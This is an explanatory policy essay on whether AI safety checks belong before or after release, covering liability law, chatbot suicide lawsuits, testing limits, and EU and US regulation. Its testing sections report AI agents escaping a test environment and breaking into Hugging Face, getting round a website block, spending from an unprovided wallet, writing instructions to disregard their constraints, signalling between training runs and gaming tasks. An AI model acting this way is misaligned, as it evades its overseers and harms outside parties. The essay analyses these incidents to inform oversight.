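Three outcomes can be stable in the simplest version of the game. Developers make unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that people use, or safe systems that people use widely. The last is stable only if the penalty is greater than the extra cost of safety. Users' rules about when to trust or distrust a developer don't change which outcomes are possible, but they strongly affect which one the population reaches and how quickly.

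The cost of checking also matters. With the small penalty of 0.1, developers in one set of simulations became safe when checking cost little. When a check cost 0.5, they swung between safe and unsafe. When it cost 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and people eventually abandoned the product. In another version, where users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, safe development continued at a cost of 1 but collapsed at 2. The exact thresholds therefore mean little, but both versions support lowering the cost of checking, for example by publishing the results of independent tests.

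The model treats all users as alike, ignoring differences in what they can see or have the means to check, and lets any user interact with any developer. It represents regulators only as a fixed penalty. Its most doubtful assumption is that a check reveals whether a system is safe. The radiologists who got more than half of their ratings wrong after bad advice had the mammograms in front of them. If checks miss most faults, even vigilant users won't leave an unsafe product, and deterrence has to come mainly from the penalty.

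### Product liability in Europe

The European Union is about to make such penalties more likely for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member countries to write it into national law. Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

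This is strict liability, so a victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers defects in the original design. It also covers defects that arise later while the developer still controls the product, such as those caused by a bad update or by the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that finds a fault after release therefore can't avoid liability by leaving the product alone.

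Victims of an AI system often can't explain how it went wrong. Htin notes that the directive requires courts to presume a link between the product and the harm when technical complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove. The victim must still show that a defect or a link is likely, and the developer can present evidence against the presumption. Courts can also order developers to disclose relevant evidence. A rule like that would have helped the subpostmasters.

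The directive has two limits that matter for early failures. In most cases, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This protects developers from the hardest part of the Collingridge dilemma, but it also weakens their reason to investigate risks that nobody understands yet. The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, so someone whom a hiring program unfairly rejects can't use it.

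In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped some of those people. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend largely on each country's law, which makes it harder for a developer selling across Europe to predict what a fault would cost.

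### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, families have sued over the design of chatbots as well as over what the companies did after release. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She argued that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children talking. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case produced no ruling on whether the design was defective.

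While the case was going on, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, though only the new model was a change in design.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for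 conversations about self-harm. If so, the precaution would probably have placed little burden on OpenAI, which would help the family's case under the Learned Hand formula.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It later announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenager might be in distress, as Metz reported for Bloomberg. In court, the company has argued that Adam broke its terms of use.

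Many similar cases have followed. In February, the Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined several suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco into one proceeding. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, objects to late correction as a business method, citing what it describes as OpenAI's strategy of releasing powerful products and learning from what happens. In a related case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause one suit while another went ahead in state court (Daily Journal, 2026). Both suits include claims of strict liability and negligence.

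Some plaintiffs are seeking restrictions on a product as well as money. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who killed himself in April 2026, want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until its safety has been independently verified, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a court agreed, a lawsuit over past harm would put a safeguard in place for children who had not yet used the product. The parents also allege that their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them. OpenAI had announced parental controls the year before, but these help only families who set them up.

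State governments can sue on behalf of people who wouldn't do so themselves. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that the company told the public ChatGPT was safe, although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. Such suits make it less likely that a company will escape penalties because its victims don't know what harmed them or can't afford a lawyer.

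Courts may not accept all the design claims. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. If courts accept the first argument, plaintiffs will lose their strict product liability claims, which fit early failures best because they depend on the condition of the product and not on how its maker behaved afterwards. Plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove carelessness.

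The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI are good evidence that companies respond to lawsuits, but not that lawsuits alone caused the changes. Both companies also faced bad publicity, new legislation and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. All of the changes were to products that people already used. Correcting those products sooner is valuable, but it isn't deterrence. Better evidence of deterrence would be if companies that had never been sued began testing long conversations with teenagers before launching new chatbots, and could show that legal risk was the reason.

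### A penalty that the system never feels

An AI system can't pay damages or lose its job, so penalties can work only through the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this makes delegating to an AI agent different from delegating to an employee. In his example, an agent has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a diagnostic, either of which might hide a real error. A scientist knows that taking such a shortcut could damage her career, a risk the agent doesn't face. Fining the agent's owner afterwards won't stop the agent from taking the shortcut.

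DeBardeleben largely accepts the reply that nobody holds an autopilot responsible either, and he agrees that the company deploying a system should answer for it. But he argues that this liability has to lead the company to put controls in place before the agent acts. For example, one program could propose a change to the simulation, an independent reviewer could examine it along with the diagnostic evidence, and another program could run it only in a restricted area where staff can undo it.

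The asymmetry is a weaker objection to deterring early failures than to deterring an agent's choices while it works. People choose the training data, the tests and the release date, and they can lose money or their jobs. In DeBardeleben's own account of a July 2026 incident, an agent being tested at OpenAI escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to attempt advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. A penalty could influence all three decisions next time.

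To change what developers do beforehand, a penalty would have to reach the people who make the relevant decisions. Htin describes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show instead of watching the road, with negligent homicide. Punishing her might make other safety drivers more attentive for a while, but it gives engineers little reason to build a car that recognises pedestrians better. Penalties can also fall on the wrong people within a company. If a manager earns a bonus for an early launch and leaves before the lawsuit arrives, the shareholders pay for a decision the manager profited from.

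Future AI systems might care about their own survival or reputation, and then the threat of a penalty could influence them directly. DeBardeleben doubts that developers should want this. A system with something to lose might hide its faults or resist being switched off, making the faults harder to find and correct.

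## Why not put all the checks before release?

Developers can't put all the checks before release, because some failures arise only when people use a system, and tests miss many of the failures that are already there. If a company could find every fault in advance, it would matter much less that reviewers lose concentration and recalls take years. But people know least about a technology while it is still easy to change. This half of Collingridge's dilemma counts against early measures.

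### What tests before release can miss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government that acts too soon may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

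Some rules already have this problem. Several governments decide which models need extra safety work by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer while they answer. A model trained below the threshold can therefore gain abilities that policymakers expected only above it.

Testing a model before release can provide evidence sooner, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that such tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Many tests rely on multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer through shortcuts. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a developer may release a model with a dangerous ability that never appeared in testing.

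In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. The standard tests missed this fault, but testing can still detect it, since the researchers found it once they looked for it.

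Rare failures are harder. Suppose that a developer tries out a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and sees no dangerous answers. With 95% confidence, the developer can then say only that the failure rate is below roughly:

3 ÷ number of test conversations = 3 in 10,000

If customers hold 10 million conversations a day, the chatbot could still give 3,000 dangerous answers daily. To be equally confident that it would give no more than one a day, the developer would need about 30 million test conversations that resemble what customers write, which is hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues mention that people have got round models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

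### Could earlier tests have caught OpenAI's agents?

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 reports of its AI agents doing things nobody had authorised. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), most of the incidents happened in May or June, and the company took months to discover or disclose them. The table lists five examples, three of them from IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), with a suggested earlier test for each.

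| What the agents did | A test that might have caught it |
|---|---|
| Got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data | Block the agent from an imitation website and see whether it stops |
| Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided | Leave a wallet in a closed test environment and see whether the agent spends from it |
| Uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it as a source | Set tasks with awkward requirements and inspect the agent's actions as well as its answers |
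| Added instructions to disregard its normal constraints to summaries of its own work | Set tasks long enough to need summaries, and read them |
| Used a software repository to exchange messages between separate training runs | Run many agents at once with a shared place to write |

None of these tests looks technically difficult, but somebody would have had to think of each one beforehand. In the file upload case, for example, a user asked for the names of lakes above a certain size, and the agent found the right answer by running a program. Its instructions required a source it could cite from a web browser, so it put its own file online and cited that. The agent would have passed a test that scored only the answer. The message exchange would not have appeared in a test of one agent working alone.

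These agents were being trained or tested when they misbehaved, so a check just before release would have come too late. Testing itself can also harm outsiders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test.

The Hugging Face attack is also the best evidence that checking earlier would have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but instead broke in, copied the original and got credit for the task. Anyone reading those training records could have seen this behavior developing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

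An outside researcher later found that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, and said catching this could have prevented the July attack. But neither OpenAI nor the researchers who reviewed the probing found evidence that it was part of that attack, according to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face*.

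More early checks don't help much if the checks are unreliable. In the hospital-data case, the AI model that graded the agent's work marked some of its responses correct. In October, another grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. Monitoring agents is a useful addition to these checks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by a group that evaluates AI models, includes no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list if companies had applied it.

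OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reward-based training, and blocked models from accessing the live internet during both. The company also warned that its September reports were not a full account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The reports can therefore illustrate how a test might miss something, but can't be used to estimate how much tests miss.

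Other failures can't occur until a product has customers. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of programs that predict house prices. If sellers base their asking prices on a program's predictions, the predictions change market prices, which then feed into the next predictions. A developer can't measure this effect before release. They could simulate it, but would have to guess how many sellers will follow the program.

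### When harm depends on what the user does

A developer may know exactly what a model can write without knowing whether it will do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing, where a criminal's email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal never shows to the model. A model would have to refuse all requests to write emails to be sure of never helping a phisher.

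Even an implausibly good filter would annoy a lot of people. Suppose one in 10,000 email requests comes from a phisher, and a filter blocks 90% of phishing requests and 1% of honest ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 900 phishing requests and 99,990 honest ones, or about 111 honest requests for every phishing request.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, where attackers use what a model has produced. An email scanner can check the links in a message. A company that hosts a model can review an account's hundreds of past requests, which together provide much more information than any single request. These defences work because they act late enough to have the information they need.

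The argument mainly concerns deliberate misuse, so it is narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They also say that studying the model makes sense when the concern is that people will rely on flawed legal or medical advice. Their case for late defences is therefore much stronger for phishing than for failures that hurt people who trusted a system.

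*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which supports early regulation, had already conceded that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on circumstances that developers can't see. Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it, and that blanket rules in either direction don't help. The two sides are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on models useless.

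They differ more over dangerous knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that would-be bioterrorists could already find the information online, and that the hard part was the laboratory work. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule out that harm is weak evidence that it will happen. Still, the stakes are high enough that a company can reasonably turn away some honest biologists, though it could hardly justify blocking 111 honest emails to stop one phisher.

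A developer might also get some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that companies verify users' identities before giving them answers that have both good and dangerous uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with the company AE Studio on limiting access to such knowledge while letting trusted users keep it. The developer would have to build the switch early, but could decide later who gets access. Verification would not stop a trusted user who turns out to be malicious.

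Safety engineers have traditionally judged a machine in its setting, for example by asking whether a self-driving car is safe on particular roads in particular weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with the upstream work that AI companies do on a model before anyone knows how customers will use it. A downstream check can still happen before people rely on the system. For example, each hospital could have tested Epic's sepsis program on its own patients after Epic released it but before doctors relied on it.

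### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm, and that harm can grow faster than the evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to other complex systems, such as financial markets and power grids, where a small failure can spread through everything connected to it. Their main analogy is a pandemic. Closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least about the disease. Once the disease has spread widely, closing them may achieve little, so the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves.

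Whether to act early or wait depends on how the harm grows. Kolt and colleagues argue that the harm from delay often compounds, while the cost of a precaution often grows by a steady amount. Suppose regulators see a 10% chance of a serious fault in a widely used program. A precaution would cost $2 million a month, and the fault, if it exists, would do $1 million of damage in the first month.

| | Over six months | Over twelve months |
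|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $12m | $24m |
| Expected damage without it, if damage stays the same each month | $0.6m | $1.2m |
| Expected damage without it, if damage doubles each month | $6.3m | $409.5m |

If the damage is steady, the precaution is a waste of money. If it doubles every month, the regulators can wait six months for better evidence but not twelve. Real damage can't double indefinitely, because a program eventually runs out of new customers. The regulators also may not know at first which pattern they face. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely a system is connected to others, which would give a program that runs a city's water supply a much higher priority than one that sorts a clinic's letters.

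They also recommend acting on partial results. If early red-teaming shows that a model has a dangerous ability, regulators could tighten the safety rules before the testers finish. OpenAI had partial evidence of this kind in May, when its engineers noticed unauthorised traffic. But a company that stopped work at every odd sign would often stop for nothing, and false alarms are easy to overlook in hindsight.

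Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early in the spread of a harm and to revise their rules as they learn. They don't argue for putting all the checks before release. A regulator that halts faulty trading software an hour after the first losses has acted early in the crisis, even if banks have used the software for years. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how fast any harm from AI has grown.

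### Collingridge's own answer

Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve his dilemma. He regarded mistakes as unavoidable and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling show that many writers who cite the dilemma neglect most of this advice. Four of his remedies apply readily to AI:

- Keep options open. A hospital that can still do a job in two ways can give one of them up.
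- Make mistakes matter less. Collingridge called a technology insensitive to error if people can discover and fix a bad decision soon, and if the mistake makes little difference to the final result.
- Keep the control cost low. This is the cost of putting a mistaken decision right. If nobody can estimate it, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because there is less money to lose.
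- Manage entrenchment. People should go on examining a technology after it has become established, and sometimes reverse even a deep commitment to it.

Control cost can change which product is the better buy. Suppose that a hospital plans to use a program for five years and then review it. The first program on offer saves $500,000 a year but would cost $3 million to replace with something else, because the hospital would have to rebuild its records and retrain its staff. The second saves $400,000 a year and would cost $200,000 to replace. By choosing the second, the hospital gives up $500,000 in savings over the five years, but avoids $2.8 million in costs if the review goes badly. The second program is the better choice if the chance of having to replace it is above:

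$500,000 ÷ $2,800,000 = about 18%

This counts only the hospital's money. If a high replacement cost would also tempt managers to keep a faulty program, the risk to patients is another reason to choose the second option.

Collingridge recognised that large, centralised technologies are often cheaper to run than more flexible ones. He associated inflexibility with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and special infrastructure, and found these in nuclear power and the space shuttle. Developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires specialised chips, so it fits part of that description. But when GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions in an evening. The finished model was easy to adjust, and much of the difficulty of withdrawing AI builds up as customers come to rely on it.

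Keeping alternatives available is difficult when products in health care, finance and education rely on the same few models. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it, and that models from different developers may share weaknesses. A hospital that switches suppliers may therefore encounter the same fault again.

Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful companies. His preference for small, reversible steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which may need large changes quickly.

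### Where control has caught up

The history of regulation is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written in about 2016, Parson reviews some forty years of mainly environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags behind a new technology but often catches up. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them clean up the exhaust. Parson also cites estimates that pollution from American coal power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. The late measures worked, but many people died before they took full effect.

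Parson describes three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have managed badly or with difficulty. The last column of the table suggests where AI might fit.

| Type of risk | Parson's examples | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Managed well: new technology, familiar kind of harm | Vehicle exhaust | The health program that predicted cost instead of need |
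| Managed well: complex systems with built-in precautions | Aviation, nuclear power | Software in closely regulated machines |
| Managed well, or luckily: dangerous research | Early genetic engineering | Hacking tests on unreleased models |
| Managed with difficulty: newly discovered kind of harm | Damage to the ozone layer | Narrow training that makes a model misbehave more widely |
| Managed with difficulty: harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones and driving | Companion chatbots |
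| Managed with difficulty: loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology, AI | AI as a whole |

Nuclear power is among the successes because strong control made up for poor knowledge, although Collingridge treated it as a prime example of his dilemma. Engineers could not work out every way a reactor might fail, but they could add several layers of backup. There were few plants, skilled organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

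Parson puts AI in the last group because the name covers many different things. A law on "AI" could burden harmless software and miss something dangerous that lawmakers had not foreseen. But he also says his types overlap, and particular AI products fit the other types better. The most capable models come from a small number of companies, as nuclear power came from a small number of plants, which should make these models easier to supervise. That advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the model after that, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. Whether AI resembles nuclear power or a loosely defined technology therefore depends partly on how developers release it.

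Parson selected and grouped these cases himself, so they can't show how often late control succeeds. He also admits that late control counts as a success only where nature can tolerate the delay without sudden or irreversible damage, and that the dangerous research may have ended well by luck. For serious risks that nobody understands yet, he recommends early controls that officials can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. This would give technical agencies more power and elected politicians less, which he accepts is a real drawback.

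### Keeping a way back

Whether a late measure works often depends on early preparation. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because it had kept that version, and a hospital can switch off its software if enough of its doctors have stayed in practice at working without it. Keeping a system reversible is an early measure that doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong.

Releasing a product in stages works the same way. If a fault harms one user in 10,000 each week, a release to 100,000 people would harm about ten a week, and a release to ten million about 1,000. The small release is also much easier to withdraw. But ten complaints are easier to overlook than 1,000, so the company would have to watch its first users closely.

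A developer can't take back a model it has published, or undo a first failure that kills someone. In those cases the check has to come beforehand, even if the evidence is poor, and for a powerful agent that may mean before testing begins. When minor faults can be undone later, a developer may not need to foresee every one, which leaves it more time to look for the faults that can't be undone.

Companies won't always voluntarily give customers a way to stop relying on their systems, because customers who can leave easily are more likely to leave. A large hospital may be able to insist on this in its contract. Its patients, and people who claim benefits from an office that uses AI, have no contract with the developer and can't negotiate for the same protection.

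## Where do present laws and company rules place their checks?

People who have no contract with a developer depend on the law, but most laws now in force apply checks when a company releases a product or after it has hurt someone. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on data and design, but most of them won't apply until December 2027 or later. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and the FDA reviews many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. Companies set the earliest checks themselves and can change them.

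The table puts the main rules in order, from training to harm.

| Stage | Rule | Does it apply now? | Early failures it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | OpenAI's safety cases and monitoring | Yes, while OpenAI keeps them | Misbehaviour that appears while a model is learning or under test |
| Training to release | EU duties for the largest general-purpose models | Yes | Dangerous abilities and poor security |
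| Use inside the company | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 53 does; the RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risks only |
| Before sale | EU duties on the data and design of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Skewed data, a badly chosen target, weak testing |
| Before sale | FDA review, including planned changes | Yes | Faults in medical devices that the manufacturer's evidence reveals |
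| During use | EU duty of human oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Errors that a reviewer can see in a single case |
| After a fault appears | EU monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Faults that show up across many cases, if the company looks for them |
| After harm | Lawsuits, including product liability | Yes | Faults that a victim can discover and prove |

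### The EU's early duties

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, assess benefit claims or form part of a medical device. Article 10 requires these companies to look for gaps and biases in their training data and to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of the American health program made a wrong assumption of this kind when it used spending as a measure of illness. Article 10 would require a developer to examine that assumption, though the developer might still reach the wrong conclusion.

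Detecting bias often requires sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital had recorded their race. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This makes an early check easier.

Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Companies do this check themselves for most systems used in hiring, education and benefits, but many medical devices need an outside assessor. A company assessing its own work may find careless mistakes, but it will probably overlook its own mistaken assumptions.

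Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The company must meet this duty when it designs the system, but the protection comes from a person checking the system later. Trained doctors still made mistakes when ChatGPT misled them, so awareness may not be enough. Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors that overseers must catch.

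Once the system is on sale, the company must collect evidence about how it performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of linking the system to the harm. Collecting this evidence could expose faults like the sepsis program's, which no single doctor could have reported.

### Which EU dates now apply?

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments took effect six days earlier and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring programs, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay covers most of the chapter on high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties to monitor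 these systems and report incidents depend on the same high-risk classification, so in practice they should not start before the new dates.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. Their providers have to meet the high-risk duties only if they significantly change the design after the deadline, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore start selling a hiring program in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If it later finds a fault that only a redesign would remove, fixing it could make the company subject to all of the duties. The rule spares companies from rebuilding products that work, but it also gives them a reason to leave such faults in place.

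Some parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. A ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or sexual images of children took effect on 2 December, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. National Law Review describes the ban as aimed at systems designed to make such images, so it may not cover a general chatbot that people misuse to make them, as they did Grok.

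The EU didn't delay its duties for general-purpose models, which power chatbots and many other products. Developers must document these models, give information to the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also test for serious risks, including risks that arise during development, and report serious incidents. The public summary gives outside testers some idea of where to look for faults left over from training, although it contains far less than the developer's own records.

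The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Its preamble also suggests that a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally will usually not be covered, so even the most powerful models can fall outside the Act if their developers never release them.

The Act would also not have covered some of the worst public failures. It treats benefits decisions as high-risk, but Robodebt applied a fixed rule written by officials, so it probably wouldn't count as AI. The Act also excludes military systems. The high-risk duties have not started, so nobody can yet say whether they reduce harm.

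### California and New York

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety and early testing duties on developers of large models (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). SB 53, which he signed the following year, relies mainly on disclosure. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

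SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, but its requirements for them are fairly loose. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks. The law doesn't require specific tests or set a limit on acceptable risk, and the state can't use it to halt an internal project. The developer must provide a separate report on each new model only when it makes the model available to others.

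The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises less in its framework is less likely to face one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, shows how limited the coverage can be. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model will evade oversight. It concentrates on severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Bias in a hiring program would not qualify, nor would a chatbot's harm to individual teenagers in separate incidents.

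New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later replaced much of the text with language based on California's SB 53 and dropped that ban. The Act should therefore cover internal use to about the same extent as SB 53. But developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

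Neither law clearly covers an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing and didn't physically hurt anyone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for a legal duty to notify any organisation whose security a model breaches during development or evaluation, though the notice would still come after the breach.

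California is using older laws to respond to that attack. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesperson said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

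The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted every unauthorised action separately. The state has also asked for court orders, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the fines.

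### The FDA and planned changes

One FDA rule uses an early check to make later correction easier. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device needs a new review. Since 2022, federal law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

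For example, the maker of a program for spotting skin disease might know that it has too few pictures of dark skin. Its plan could say that it will add pictures from three more hospitals, retrain the program, and release the new version only if accuracy improves on dark skin and doesn't fall on light skin. The maker would then have the tests and the permission ready before doctors started relying on the program.

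The plan covers only changes that someone foresaw. If the manufacturer had trained the program to predict the wrong thing, adding more images or records would not correct it, and changing what it predicts would probably require a new review. A manufacturer can also have permission to fix a device and never do so. It is unknown whether devices with these plans have fewer recalls or get faster repairs than similar devices without them.

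### Could federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. Neither the order nor the proposed policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports, and critics argue that the administration can't override state law by itself.

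The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred states from adding new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly cover the same areas. But on 19 November, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it isn't clear what kind of AI law they will pursue.

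States can also weaken their rules without an order from Congress. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on notices to the public, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were challenging the original in court. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had never enforced the old law, so its early duties were not tested in practice.

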